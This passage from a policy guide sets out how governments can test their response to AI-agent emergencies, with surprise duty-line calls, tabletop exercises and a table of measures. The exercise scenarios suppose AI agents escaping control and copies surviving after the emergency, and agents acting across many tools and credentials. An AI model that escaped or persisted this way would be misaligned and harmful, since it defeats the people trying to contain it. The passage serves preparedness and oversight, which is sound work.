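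CISA's first AI exercise with companies lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to SecurityWeek. It covered only incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information, so it omitted the same cases that Australia's definition of a cyber incident leaves out.

NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 people, and participants doubted that ordinary incident response would work for AI agents. An agent may use many tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it, and responders may have to revoke its credentials everywhere. An AI system can also respond differently to similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Cloud companies and resellers often hold the evidence, so participants wanted contracts to require notification and access to records. They also discussed exercises built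 around agent failures. According to MeriTalk, NIST set no deadlines for the guidance it plans to write in response.

### Testing the rule

The easiest test to run is an unannounced call. Someone rings the duty line on a Sunday night, says it is a drill, and asks to speak to a person who can order a hold. The test takes a few minutes and needs no prepared scenario.

A few successful calls are weak evidence that a decider can be reliably reached in time. If ten calls out of ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 90%. Making 29 calls would take more than two years at one a month, or about seven months at one a week. Most calls can go to deputies, so the minister need not be woken every week.

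Other weaknesses only appear in a longer exercise, in which the organisers should remove the leader without warning. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, quotes a consultant who sometimes does this to energy companies by telling them that their chief information officer is stuck in a lift. A minister's staff may then guess what the minister would want, even though the rule requires them to call the deputy.

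Conflicting advice is another good test. The institute might put the chance of an escape at 70% while the cyber agency puts it at 20%. The players should find out whether both have seen the same logs before averaging the two estimates.

Somebody, preferably a lawyer who has worked for an AI developer, should also play a developer that disagrees. The developer could insist that its agents aren't involved, refuse to share logs because they contain customers' data, and ask for another day. The duty officer has to record the objection and decide anyway. The exercise should continue until the players have ended the emergency while still unsure whether a copy of the agents survives.

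Some of the scenarios should be harmless, because players who face a real emergency in every exercise learn that the right answer is always to act. With a mixture, a government could also make its first rough estimates of how often its offices miss emergencies and how often they raise false alarms. It needs those estimates to decide how many offices should have to agree.

| Measure | How to collect it | Sign of trouble |
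|---|---|---|
| Minutes to reach a decider | Time the unannounced calls, including nights and holidays | More than 15 minutes in over a tenth of calls |
| Share of players who name the same owner | Ask each player to write down a name before any discussion | Below 90% |
| Minutes from notice to the victim's warning | Run a clock during the exercise | More than 30 |
| Orders understood correctly | Ask the developer exactly what it would switch off | Any difference from what the official meant |
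| Wrong decisions | Compare the players' decisions with the scenario's hidden facts | Players act on nearly every harmless case, or miss real ones |

The targets are starting points that a government should adjust after its first few exercises. The second measure is particularly useful because players who talk before writing their answers tend to agree with whoever sounds most confident. If seven of 12 players write down the cyber agency and the rest name four other offices, the government has an ownership gap, regardless of how the one-page rule is worded.
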